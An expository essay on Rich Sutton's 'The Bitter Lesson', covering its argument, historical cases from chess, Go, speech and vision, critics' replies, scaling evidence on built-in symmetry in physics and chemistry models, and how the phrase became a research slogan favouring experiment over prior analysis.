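# The bitter lesson and the preference for experiment over theory in deep learning

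## Experiment, theory and scale in deep learning

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which computers learn tasks by fitting large neural networks to data. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use it, including the language models behind chatbots. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods, which keep improving as more computation becomes available, end up far ahead of methods that researchers build from their own knowledge of a subject. His claim is about what to build into AI systems, but many machine learning researchers came to treat it also as a reason to run a large experiment first and analyse it later. A person could accept either claim without the other.

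### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a program made up mostly of numbers, called parameters, which set how strongly each of many simple units affects the units in the next layer. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, finds their values during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how the algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the model makes mistakes. In an image model, the first layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers may learn to combine them into faces.

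For a language model, a mistake is a bad guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss puts a number on the mistake. If the model gave probability p to the token that really came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. That is zero for a model that was certain and right, about 0.69 when p was one half, and about 4.6 when p was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average over an enormous body of text. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic step as

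θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and ∇L for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The parameters overshoot if η is too large, and progress is very slow if it is too small. The researcher chooses η before training starts, which makes it a hyperparameter, like the number of layers or the number of examples in each step.

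Compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per training token.

Suppose a researcher wonders whether to double the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001. The researcher could test this on the standard trial model from *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models. The model has about one billion parameters and trains on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. By the rule of thumb, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The researcher trains the model twice, changing only the learning rate. Say the first run ends at a loss of 2.50 and the second at 2.47. If that gap is larger than the one between two runs that differ only in their random starting point, the researcher can choose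 the higher rate without knowing why it worked better.

The Hugging Face team points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next token is easier to guess, but that this doesn't make it the more capable model. So researchers use benchmarks as well as loss, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. GSM8K, for example, consists of about 1,300 school-level math word problems.

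A result on a small model may not hold for a large one. In the team's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be ruled out, but a change that helps needs a longer trial before it can be trusted. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, the team ran more than 100 trials. These took 115,200 hours of chip time, compared with 276,480 for the main run, and a restart and debugging took another 46,080. Answering a single question by experiment takes little compute, but doing so routinely takes a lot, which is one reason to want a way to predict the results.

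### Four things that go by the name of theory

Disputes about whether theory matters in deep learning often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by "theory". The word refers to at least four kinds of work.

Some theorists prove limits on how badly a method can do. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, reproduce an example from Zakerinia and colleagues, who studied a learner that handles n tasks at once:

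R ≤ R̂ + √[(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2mn]

R is the average error on new cases and R̂ the average error on the training examples, of which there are m per task. ℓ is the number of bits needed to write down all n models together, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million bits, a hundred million examples in all and a δ of 5%, the square root comes to about 0.06, so a learner that errs on 10% of its training examples will err on at most about 16% of new ones. The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any source of data from which the examples are independent draws. Gan and colleagues note that web text, with its mixed and overlapping sources, does not fit that assumption. The guarantee is also little help to a researcher choosing between two learning rates, because a setting with a guaranteed maximum error of 17% may still do better than one with a maximum of 16%.

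A fitted regularity is a formula whose constants come from experiments. The scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute, are the famous case. Gan and colleagues describe a less famous one, the "data mixing laws" of Ye and colleagues, for deciding how much of the training text should come from each source. If r_j is the share of text from source j, the loss on subject i is

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

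A researcher trains small models on various mixtures, fits c, k and t to the results, and uses the formula to predict the loss for a mixture that nobody has tried. This saves money, but it doesn't explain the loss, because nothing in the formula accounts for the values of the constants. The scaling laws have the same limitation. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet robustly derive the laws' exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

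Mechanistic prediction starts from an account of how the system works. The update rule above gives a short example. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, then 1 − ηλ is below −1, and each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, higher than before. With a learning rate η of 0.01, training should therefore become unstable wherever the curvature exceeds 200. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of images at several learning rates. Each time, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value.

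The valley argument gives the threshold, but taken alone it implies that training should diverge once the threshold is crossed. Researchers first observed the hovering and later worked out that the oscillations themselves push the parameters towards flatter regions. Only then could they predict the path of training closely. The best-developed account also covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset, and large language models are not trained that way.

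In *Position*, a paper on how the field should judge research, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that too few people ask what we should see in a real model if a given idea about its mechanism is right. Engineers who try to improve benchmark scores ask what works, and theorists ask what must be true under certain assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction came before the test. Mathematics for infinitely wide networks implies that a network should at first behave like a much simpler, linearised version of itself, and that the match should be closer for wider networks. Lee and colleagues trained both versions and compared them.

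Hazard analysis differs from all of these in its aim, which is to search systematically for hazards before anyone runs the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. For an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, the analysts might ask which networks it can reach, what it could do if its task turned out to be impossible, and who can stop it. They produce a list of things to prevent, which can include events that never happen. Among the risk management practices the report names, capability evaluations need a trained model and incident reports need an incident, but threat modelling, which looks for vulnerabilities, can begin before either exists.

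The report's glossary also describes emergent capabilities as hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. A safety engineer can take this as a reason to search widely for hazards before the training run, while an experimentalist can take it as a reason to stop speculating and look at what the model does.

### The experiment-first norm

The experimentalist's answer follows what can be called the experiment-first norm, the working rule that the best way to settle a question about a model is to train or run it, at scale if possible, rather than analyse it beforehand. The norm affects the four kinds of theory differently. It favours fitted regularities, since they consist of experiments. Proofs of worst-case limits get less attention, which probably matters little to anyone choosing between two settings. Researchers can still make mechanistic predictions, but they have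 less reason to. When the answer will arrive in a day and a half, spending an afternoon writing down a guess looks like a waste, yet without that guess the result can't count against anybody's account of the mechanism.

Hazard analysis directly conflicts with the preference for experiment over theory. Its purpose is to identify a run's harms before it starts, so running the experiment cannot replace it. This matters a good deal for an agent with internet access, but hardly at all for a small text model on one machine.

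Simon and colleagues write that researchers still train networks with methods discovered largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. This is evidence of a habit, but not necessarily of a norm, since people might experiment simply because nothing else works yet. A habit becomes a norm when people cite it as a reason and reward those who follow it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a comparable norm, the preference for simple models. It reports that researchers in older machine learning "routinely evoked and followed" this norm, whereas deep learning uses rich, generic models that fit poorly with it. The paper adds that even where theory supports a preference for simplicity, how far to follow it depends on the learning problem. Similarly, the advice to test everything may be sound where runs need few resources, can be repeated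 and do no harm, but weaker elsewhere.

Evidence for a norm could come from what researchers write, how laboratories approve work, what journals and conferences accept, and whom employers hire. The clearest text is the Hugging Face guide, which says that "reasoning alone isn't enough", calls machine learning an experimental science and insists that "no change should go untested". This is laboratory procedure as well as opinion, because a change that has not passed a trial does not go into the model. But the guide also opens by urging readers at length to think about why they are training a model at all, and warns that testing irrelevant choices wastes compute, however well the tests are run. Its rule is to use reasoning to choose the questions and experiments to answer them, which is milder than the slogan, and it comes from one team building small open models. A laboratory that refused to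 approve a large run without a written prediction or a list of hazards would be evidence against the norm.

Diaz-Rodriguez describes a "complexity premium" in peer review: reviewers treat scale and complexity as signs of depth and can reject a sharp idea because it lacks large benchmark results. This only partly supports the claim that the field prefers experiment over theory, since Diaz-Rodriguez says reviewers are also impressed by intricate theorems. The premium therefore disadvantages small, simple work, whether theoretical or experimental. The paper is also a position paper, and a count of actual referee reports would be stronger evidence. Evidence on hiring would come from job advertisements, pay, and who gets access to chips.

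### From the essay to the norm

Critics say the bitter lesson helped to push prior analysis out of favour. Their argument is a chain of five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Sutton generalises from history. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods with more computation overtook hand-built knowledge. The generalisation may be mistaken, or may hold for those fields and not for others.
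2. Researchers take the generalisation as a rule. Perhaps few do. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay from a series attached to a leading machine learning conference, separates a soft reading, that methods relying on computation have historically won, from a hard one, that scale is all you need. Its author doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard one.
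3. The success of large models confirms the rule. It does so only if computation was responsible. The ICLR Blogposts essay credits the scale of human-written text as well, which would make language models a poor example of doing without human knowledge.
4. People extend the rule from how to build agents to how to do research. Sutton warns against building our discoveries into the agent. A researcher who predicts the outcome of a training run builds nothing into it.
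5. Prior analysis loses standing. It may have lost standing for some other reason, such as its own record, or only some kinds of it may have suffered.

The fourth claim needs particular care because researchers may have made the extension even if the essay doesn't justify it. The fifth could be true even if all the others were false. Researchers who can answer a question in two days with eight chips would probably have come to prefer experiments even without Sutton's essay.

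## What Sutton's essay argues

Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019. It takes about five minutes to read, and its argument has four premises.

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have massively more of it.
2. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed. With a fixed amount, they would have few ways to improve a system other than building in what people know.
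3. Built-in knowledge brings quick gains, but these level off, and the complications it adds make a system worse at using more computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows. A program searches when it tries many possibilities, such as chess moves, and compares the results. It learns when it adjusts itself to data or experience.

Sutton concludes that general methods work best in the long run, and that researchers should build into a system only the methods that let it find things out for itself.

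Suppose a hand-built program scores 70 out of 100 and never improves, while a general one starts at 40 and gains five points whenever computation doubles. The general program catches up after six doublings, which takes twelve years if each doubling takes two. A researcher on a three-year grant would see the hand-built program ahead throughout. This result depends on the third premise, that built-in knowledge slows later improvement. If it didn't, the general program would never catch up, and if built-in knowledge sped up improvement, the hand-built program's lead would grow every year.

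Sutton supports the premise with four "historical observations". AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. This always helps at first and pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the approach even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. "Always" and "eventually" are strong words for a generalisation from four cases, and Sutton doesn't say how he chose them.

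### The four cases

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue relied on massive search. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that this account is incomplete. Custom chips let Deep Blue examine roughly 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match.

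Two decades later AlphaZero, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, used no such features and learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, chess supports Sutton's argument over a period of twenty years, but favors combining knowledge with search over a period of five.

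The blog essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* describes a later case from chess. Leela, a program that learned by self-play on an enormous scale, had become the best in the world. The developers of its rival Stockfish then replaced their hand-written evaluation of positions with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, kept their efficient search, and overtook Leela. This counts against the idea that the bigger model wins, but much less against Sutton's argument, because the Stockfish team replaced human judgement with a learned evaluation.

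Earlier Go programmers had used knowledge of the game to avoid searching. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with learning, and AlphaGo Zero then learned without the human games that AlphaGo had used. People still supplied the rules, the self-play procedure and the form of the search. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* suggests that this family of programs contradicts the bitter lesson, because later versions needed less hardware than the first AlphaGo, which played on 176 graphics chips. But the same article puts the training of AlphaGo Zero at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Much of the computation had moved from playing to learning, and Sutton counts learning, like search, as a general method. MuZero, which learned its own model of each game, is better evidence for the critics because it trained on a quarter or a fifth as many chips as AlphaZero. Improved chips explain part of that reduction, and human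 ideas explain some of the rest.

Speech recognition fits the essay's argument best. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, and estimated the probabilities from recordings. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later did better still with less human knowledge and more data. The winning methods still used some human knowledge, since a hidden Markov model makes assumptions about speech, and engineers long paired it with hand-built pronunciation dictionaries. Sutton's argument requires only that each generation of methods relied on such knowledge less than the one before.

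Early vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges, "generalised cylinders" (simple solids that combine to form a shape) or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches of an image. Convolutional networks learn their own features. KDnuggets compares AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, with the much older LeNet-5. The designs are similar, though AlexNet has five convolutional layers instead of three. The main differences were the graphics chips and the size of the training set, as Sutton would expect, although people had labelled the images.

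Convolution is the human design that remained. The network slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so if it learns to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. This is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model that makes it favour some solutions over others. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Yet a few paragraphs later he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and convolution builds in a symmetry of position. The two passages are consistent only if the lesson is about how much to build in.

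### What the argument needs

Besides relying on fast computers, the cases all involve tasks where success is easy to measure, as *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out. A game-playing program wins or loses, and a transcript or a label is right or wrong. But a company that wants software to run its office may be unable to define good work, and any score it chooses can be gamed.

Each trial also took little computation, and a bad move in a practice game harmed nobody. In chess and Go, the supply of data grows with compute because a program that plays itself produces its own examples. The supply of human-written text does not grow that way, and according to *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Sutton has since argued that language models are on the wrong path because they imitate humans. Materials science falls between these cases. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (Keane,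 Onwuli and colleagues, 2026) studies models of atoms, for which more computation does produce more data, but every new training example requires a demanding quantum-mechanical calculation.

Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the essay can't be used to predict which approach will work best over the next decade. A defender can answer that Sutton describes the direction of a field and leaves the planning of projects to others. That is a fair defence of the essay's history, but it makes the lesson much less useful as advice.

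### Did human ingenuity only move elsewhere?

Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that human designers were still doing the intellectual work, only in a different place. They choose the network's architecture and training regime. They also encode what they want it to learn in millions of labels, which Brooks considers equally a way of building in knowledge. He expected that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that networks lacked other knowledge they needed, such as colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under changing light. One network classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no human makes, because people know that stop signs are red.

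On labels, defenders can fairly reply that a person who labels a picture "stop sign" doesn't have to explain how they recognised it, whereas the hand-built approach failed largely because people could not explain such things. On position, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that transformers, which lack built-in convolution, can end up treating transformed images more consistently than convolutional networks do. This shows that networks can learn such regularities, but Brooks's objection was about the resources needed to learn them.

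Brooks also noted that Moore's law was slowing, but Sutton's first premise concerns the price of computation, which can fall for other reasons. Nielsen expected specialised chips and other improvements to bring perhaps another factor of a million over several decades. He added that organisations would become willing to spend far more on training. That spending would also produce larger models, but it would not make computation cheaper, and it would be part of the total cost that Brooks proposed to count for a solution.

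Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, answered Sutton in a Twitter thread. His "sweet lesson" is that many of the methods that scale, including attention, self-play and reinforcement learning, are human inventions. Peike Li replies in a blog post that the two lessons apply to different layers of a system. Learned features have replaced hand-crafted ones, but people still design the architecture. This seems right, and it fits Sutton's conclusion that researchers should build methods of discovery. Researchers still have to distinguish those methods from domain knowledge, and convolution could count as either.

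Recent evidence also supports Brooks's suspicion that the design work moves elsewhere. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, molecules and proteins. Researchers in several fields first converted such data to text, found the results inadequate, and then added components that represent the data's structure directly. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". A defender of Sutton could object that the review is mostly about the limits of text as a format, and that a general learner might do better with the raw data.

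Nielsen's remaining objection is that Sutton considers only problems that suit his argument. Nobody uses deep learning to make a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, human insight into algorithms has contributed far more than faster chips. Nielsen anticipates the reply that these are not AI problems, and says that this reply defines AI as whatever is hard to do with older methods. Another of his examples, the operating system, is dated because language models now write a great deal of software, although that software is still ordinary code that runs without a neural network.

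### Symmetries in physics and chemistry

The most specific counterexamples come from physics. Nielsen quotes the high-energy physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems are nearly hopeless for traditional deep learning but workable once researchers build in the symmetries. Cranmer's example is lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of fields on a grid of points. Its central symmetry, gauge symmetry, means that physicists can change the mathematical description of the field separately at every point without changing anything physical. A model therefore has more of this symmetry to learn on a larger grid.

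*Advances in machine-learning-based sampling motivated by lattice quantum chromodynamics* (2023) reports that networks for generating field configurations trained successfully only with exact gauge symmetry built in, but did not need built-in symmetry under shifts and rotations of the grid. *Sampling using SU(N) gauge equivariant flows* (2020) describes a sampler with built-in gauge symmetry whose network learned the small set of grid rotations and reflections. Even a small symmetry can be worth building in, however. *Learning Lattice Quantum Field Theories with Equivariant Continuous Flows* (2022) reports that removing one made sampling less efficient, and that the drop in efficiency grew with the size of the grid.

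Molecular modelling makes it possible to put rough numbers on the difference. The energy of a group of atoms stays the same if someone rotates the group or lists the atoms in another order. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many transformed copies of each example a network would need in order to learn such facts. For mirror images the answer is two. For rotations, they take a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and cover it at a resolution of 0.1:

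4π(4)² / (0.1)² ≈ 20,000

Covering every ordering of 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30! copies, or about 2.7 × 10³². A network may generalise from fewer copies than this crude count implies. Still, growing computation could plausibly deal with the rotations but could not deal with the orderings, so this arithmetic makes it unnecessary to test the orderings by experiment.

Rotations are therefore the fair test of Sutton's third premise, and researchers have compared models that build them in with plain ones that don't. They usually fit a scaling law of the form

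L = F / C^γ

where L is the loss and C the compute. A smaller F is a head start. A larger γ means faster improvement, so that the gap widens with scale.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer, one plain and one with symmetry built in, to predict how rigid objects move and collide, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The exponent γ, which measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows, was 0.268 for the plain model and 0.236 for the symmetric one, not a clear difference given the uncertainty. But the symmetric model's loss was about half as large at every budget, and by the fitted formula the plain model would need about 13 times the compute to halve its loss. These comparisons use idealised operation counts. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, which might cancel most of the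 symmetric model's advantage. When data were scarce, training on rotated and shifted copies of the examples let the plain model catch up, given enough passes through them.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) report stronger evidence against Sutton's argument in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, which cites his essay as support for the view it disputes. They trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecular samples. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.142 for the plain model, 0.173 and 0.255 for two symmetric ones, and 0.403 for eSEN, which represents rotations in the most detail. Ten times the compute therefore cut the plain model's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. Penalising the plain model for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent. If these results hold at larger scales, the advantage of built-in knowledge will keep growing with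 compute instead of levelling off.

This result is open to doubt because each model had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip and the architectures differ in more than symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers, which trained unstably in their tests, so the low exponent may be specific to one plain design. An exponent can also change while the architecture stays the same. Keane and colleagues, who measured improvement with data instead of compute, changed it by a factor of 1.6 to 2 just by choosing the training examples differently.

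Bigi and colleagues provide the best evidence in defence of Sutton's essay. Their largest model has 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. It scored 0.924 on a benchmark for finding stable materials, against 0.925 for a version of eSEN. A smaller model had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven molecular test sets, and lower force errors on five. However, the models without rotational symmetry needed more passes through the data, and the materials scores come from averaging predictions over many rotations. These models also have the symmetries of position and order built in, so they only have to learn rotational symmetry, which is feasible to learn from data.

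The bitter lesson has not settled whether chemistry models should have rotational symmetry built in. *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that chemists had largely turned against built-in symmetry after the success of AlphaFold 3, a model of protein structure without it, but that a symmetric version of Zatom-1's own architecture learned faster and scored higher. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that symmetric models remain fast and accurate on extremely large datasets.

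Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This explains the cases well, because a chess master's judgement or a phonetician's account of speech is partial and sometimes wrong, so building it in can exclude good solutions, while building in an exact symmetry excludes only wrong ones. A defender might add that Sutton's target was "how we think we think", which a law of physics does not describe. Restricting the lesson in this way is sensible, though Sutton did list symmetries among the things that should not be built in.

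### Researchers' time and the essay's omissions

Sutton twice discusses the time researchers spend putting knowledge of a subject into a system. He first says that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict but in practice do, since "time spent on one is time not spent on the other" and people become psychologically committed to an approach. Later, discussing speech and games, he says that trying to make systems work the way researchers thought their own minds worked was a "colossal waste" of the researchers' time. He does not discuss time spent working out why a training method is stable or what a larger model will be able to do.

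The essay does not contain the words "theory", "experiment", "prediction" or "safety". Sutton judges methods by how well they perform, and none of his premises bears on whether a system that performs well might also cause harm.

Sutton does show some interest in understanding. Katherine Bailey objected in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) that, as KDnuggets summarises it, the point of AI research is to understand intelligence, and that researchers had mistaken the metric for the goal. But Sutton complains in his closing sentence that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how the process of discovery works, a point that a theorist of learning could quote with approval. Nielsen warned against trying to settle from first principles where the lesson applies, and told readers to proceed empirically. That advice is closer to the experiment-first norm than anything in Sutton's essay.

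## How the essay became a slogan

The attitude is older than Sutton's essay. Anna Rogers, the language researcher who wrote the ICLR Blogposts essay, illustrates an early form of it with a remark by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, that every time he fired a linguist, the speech recogniser got better. Sutton gave the attitude a general argument and a name short enough to use in conversation.

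At first people mostly argued with Sutton. Brooks and Whiteson replied in 2019 that human design had moved elsewhere. Later that year, Fabian Sinz and colleagues agreed in *Neuron* that flexible methods had so far always beaten handcrafted knowledge in the long run, but added that no system can generalise without the right assumptions, even if nobody states them. This is hard to dispute, since many rules fit any finite set of examples. A general method therefore also has an inductive bias, and researchers have to find a good one.

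In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could learn many tasks from a few examples in its input, without further training. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, responded with "The Scaling Hypothesis", which goes further than Sutton's comparison of kinds of method over decades. It proposes that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger versions of it.

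Branwen also gave a reason to expect larger models to do better. A model that predicts text first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar. After that, it can reduce its loss much further only by getting harder things right. For example, being able to do a sum helps it predict the last line of the working. This early case for scale was therefore partly a prediction based on how models learn, made before anyone had trained the larger models.

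Researchers soon cited the lesson to justify their designs. Google's "Switch Transformers" said that simple architectures surpass more complicated algorithms when given generous computation, data and parameters. The paper's own network can have a trillion parameters because it uses only a small part of them for each token. This is a clever human design, so it supports Whiteson's view as much as Sutton's.

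"A Generalist Agent", DeepMind's 2022 paper on Gato, made the more careful claim that generic models had tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". Gato was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on about 450 of 604 control tasks, so it hadn't overtaken the specialists, but the bitter lesson was a reason to expect that a successor would. Gato also still depended on specialised agents, because it had learned largely by imitating recordings of them.

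Another 2022 paper, "Beyond the Imitation Game", presented a large benchmark to help researchers learn what language models could do, partly so they could avoid spending effort on problems that scale alone would probably solve. Here the lesson had become advice about which research to do. But following that advice requires a forecast of what scale will solve, which the lesson doesn't provide.

### Twenty years of computer vision papers

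Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far one field had followed Sutton's principles. They sampled about 200 papers from each year of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each title and abstract and gave it a score from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- learning over hand engineering
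- search over hand-made rules of thumb
- ability to improve with more computation
- generality
- reliance on fundamental principles over imitation of human cognition

The scores for learning and use of computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise similarly. The steepest change began about four years before Sutton published the essay, which suggests that in computer vision the essay mostly gave a name to what researchers were already doing.

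The citation figures suggest the same, since the link between a paper's score and its citations was strongest before the essay existed. Yousefi and Collins fitted the logarithm of each paper's citations to its total score out of 50. For 2015 the coefficient was 0.141, so each extra point was associated with about 15% more citations (e^0.141 ≈ 1.15). The figure was about 20% for 2017 but only 6% for 2019. They detected no relationship for 2021, though one returned in later years.

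No human expert checked the scores. The three models agreed fairly well on four of the scales and hardly at all on the fifth, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. The instructions used deep learning as an example of learning and gradient descent as an example of search, so a high score may show little more than that an abstract describes a neural network. In that case, the citation result shows only that people cited deep learning papers while deep learning was taking over the field. None of the scales records whether a team predicted its results or analysed its method beforehand, so the study provides evidence about what vision researchers built but almost none about the experiment-first norm.

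### A test for ideas and for software

By August 2025 the phrase was "having a moment", as *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* put it. People had started calling a person or an idea "bitter lesson pilled", after the red pill that reveals reality in *The Matrix*. That autumn Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that researchers at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an approach is sufficiently "pilled" as a proxy for whether it will work or is worth pursuing.

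Rejecting an idea because it isn't "pilled" is an odd use of the slogan for people who prefer experiments. They are making a prediction without running an experiment, and the general principle they rely on is itself a fairly loose theory.

Software developers have applied the bitter lesson to AI agents. A developer may build a workflow around a model, with separate steps for planning, writing code and reviewing it. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Zmiev (2026) argues that every such workflow becomes useless when a better model appears, and gives this as his summary of the lesson. He writes that reasoning models removed the need for elaborate prompts, and that later models could keep track of long task lists without a separate planning mode.

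Some experimental evidence supports Zmiev. Dan Luu had agents write a compression program using 26 different sets of testing instructions, along with some popular ready-made ones. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and those given the popular instructions underperformed. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, an agent with almost nothing built around the model matched or beat two commercial products that had much more.

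These results support the practice of removing a workflow to see whether the agent gets worse. They are weaker support for Sutton's generalisation, which concerns decades of falling computation costs. A workflow that helps for six months may easily be worth the week it took to build. Zmiev also accepts that some customisation remains useful, and that many of the workflows still make sense with small models that run on a developer's own machine. Some steps exist to limit what an agent can do, such as requiring a person to approve any deletion of data. A smarter model could make that requirement less necessary, but a higher benchmark score wouldn't show that it had.

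### Two readings of the lesson

Rogers's distinction between a soft and a hard reading helps sort these uses. The Gato paper needed only the soft reading, that relying on computation has historically worked better than relying on human knowledge. Branwen's hypothesis is close to the hard reading, that scale is all you need, although it still requires someone to find the scalable architecture first.

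In the ICLR Blogposts essay, Rogers rejects the hard reading because large models still have faults that nobody knows how to fix by scaling. They get facts wrong, for instance, and they don't reliably separate instructions from the text they are processing, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page. She considers their usefulness a separate question, since much weaker models were useful too.

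Her more original argument is about the soft reading. Sutton warned researchers against building in their own knowledge of a subject, but his warning doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data. A chess program that plays itself can choose which positions to study, and it gets equally reliable information from all of them. A language model depends on text that people wrote, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. If the soft reading is right in general, this dependence on people should be a serious weakness. But language models succeeded, perhaps largely because of human knowledge at scale.

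In her view, synthetic data, meaning text a model generates for training, doesn't close the loophole. It can give a new model more examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries still have to come from people. She also points to teams that select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Programmers once wrote hundreds of rules by hand, and now they collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common cases well but misses rare ones, and nobody knows which ones are missing.

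A defender of the soft reading could answer, as with image labels, that no researcher had to understand grammar well enough to program it. That difference is real, and it explains why the approach scaled so far. The dependence remains, though, and the argument based on it is much stronger for history or customer service than for subjects where a computer can check the answer. In those subjects, a model can generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, much as a chess program does.

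### Sutton's dissent

Sutton largely agrees with Rogers about the data. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him, in *Richard Sutton*, that people had used his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether the models were a case of the lesson, since they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses to one that doesn't.

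Sutton objects to what language models learn from. They learn what a person would say, and in his view nothing in that process defines the right thing to say, whereas an agent that acts in the world and receives a reward can find out whether an action was good. Language models also stop learning once training ends, so they can't adjust when something unexpected happens.

Patel asked why researchers shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge had always been possible, but that in practice it had always turned out badly because researchers became locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason. "Always" is too strong, since AlphaGo started from human games and still beat the best players.

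People who use the slogan rarely repeat two other remarks from the interview. Sutton said that language models are "not a good way to do science", because nobody knows what was in their training data, so nobody can tell why they get things right. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once millions of AI researchers could hand-craft solutions, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next seventy years.

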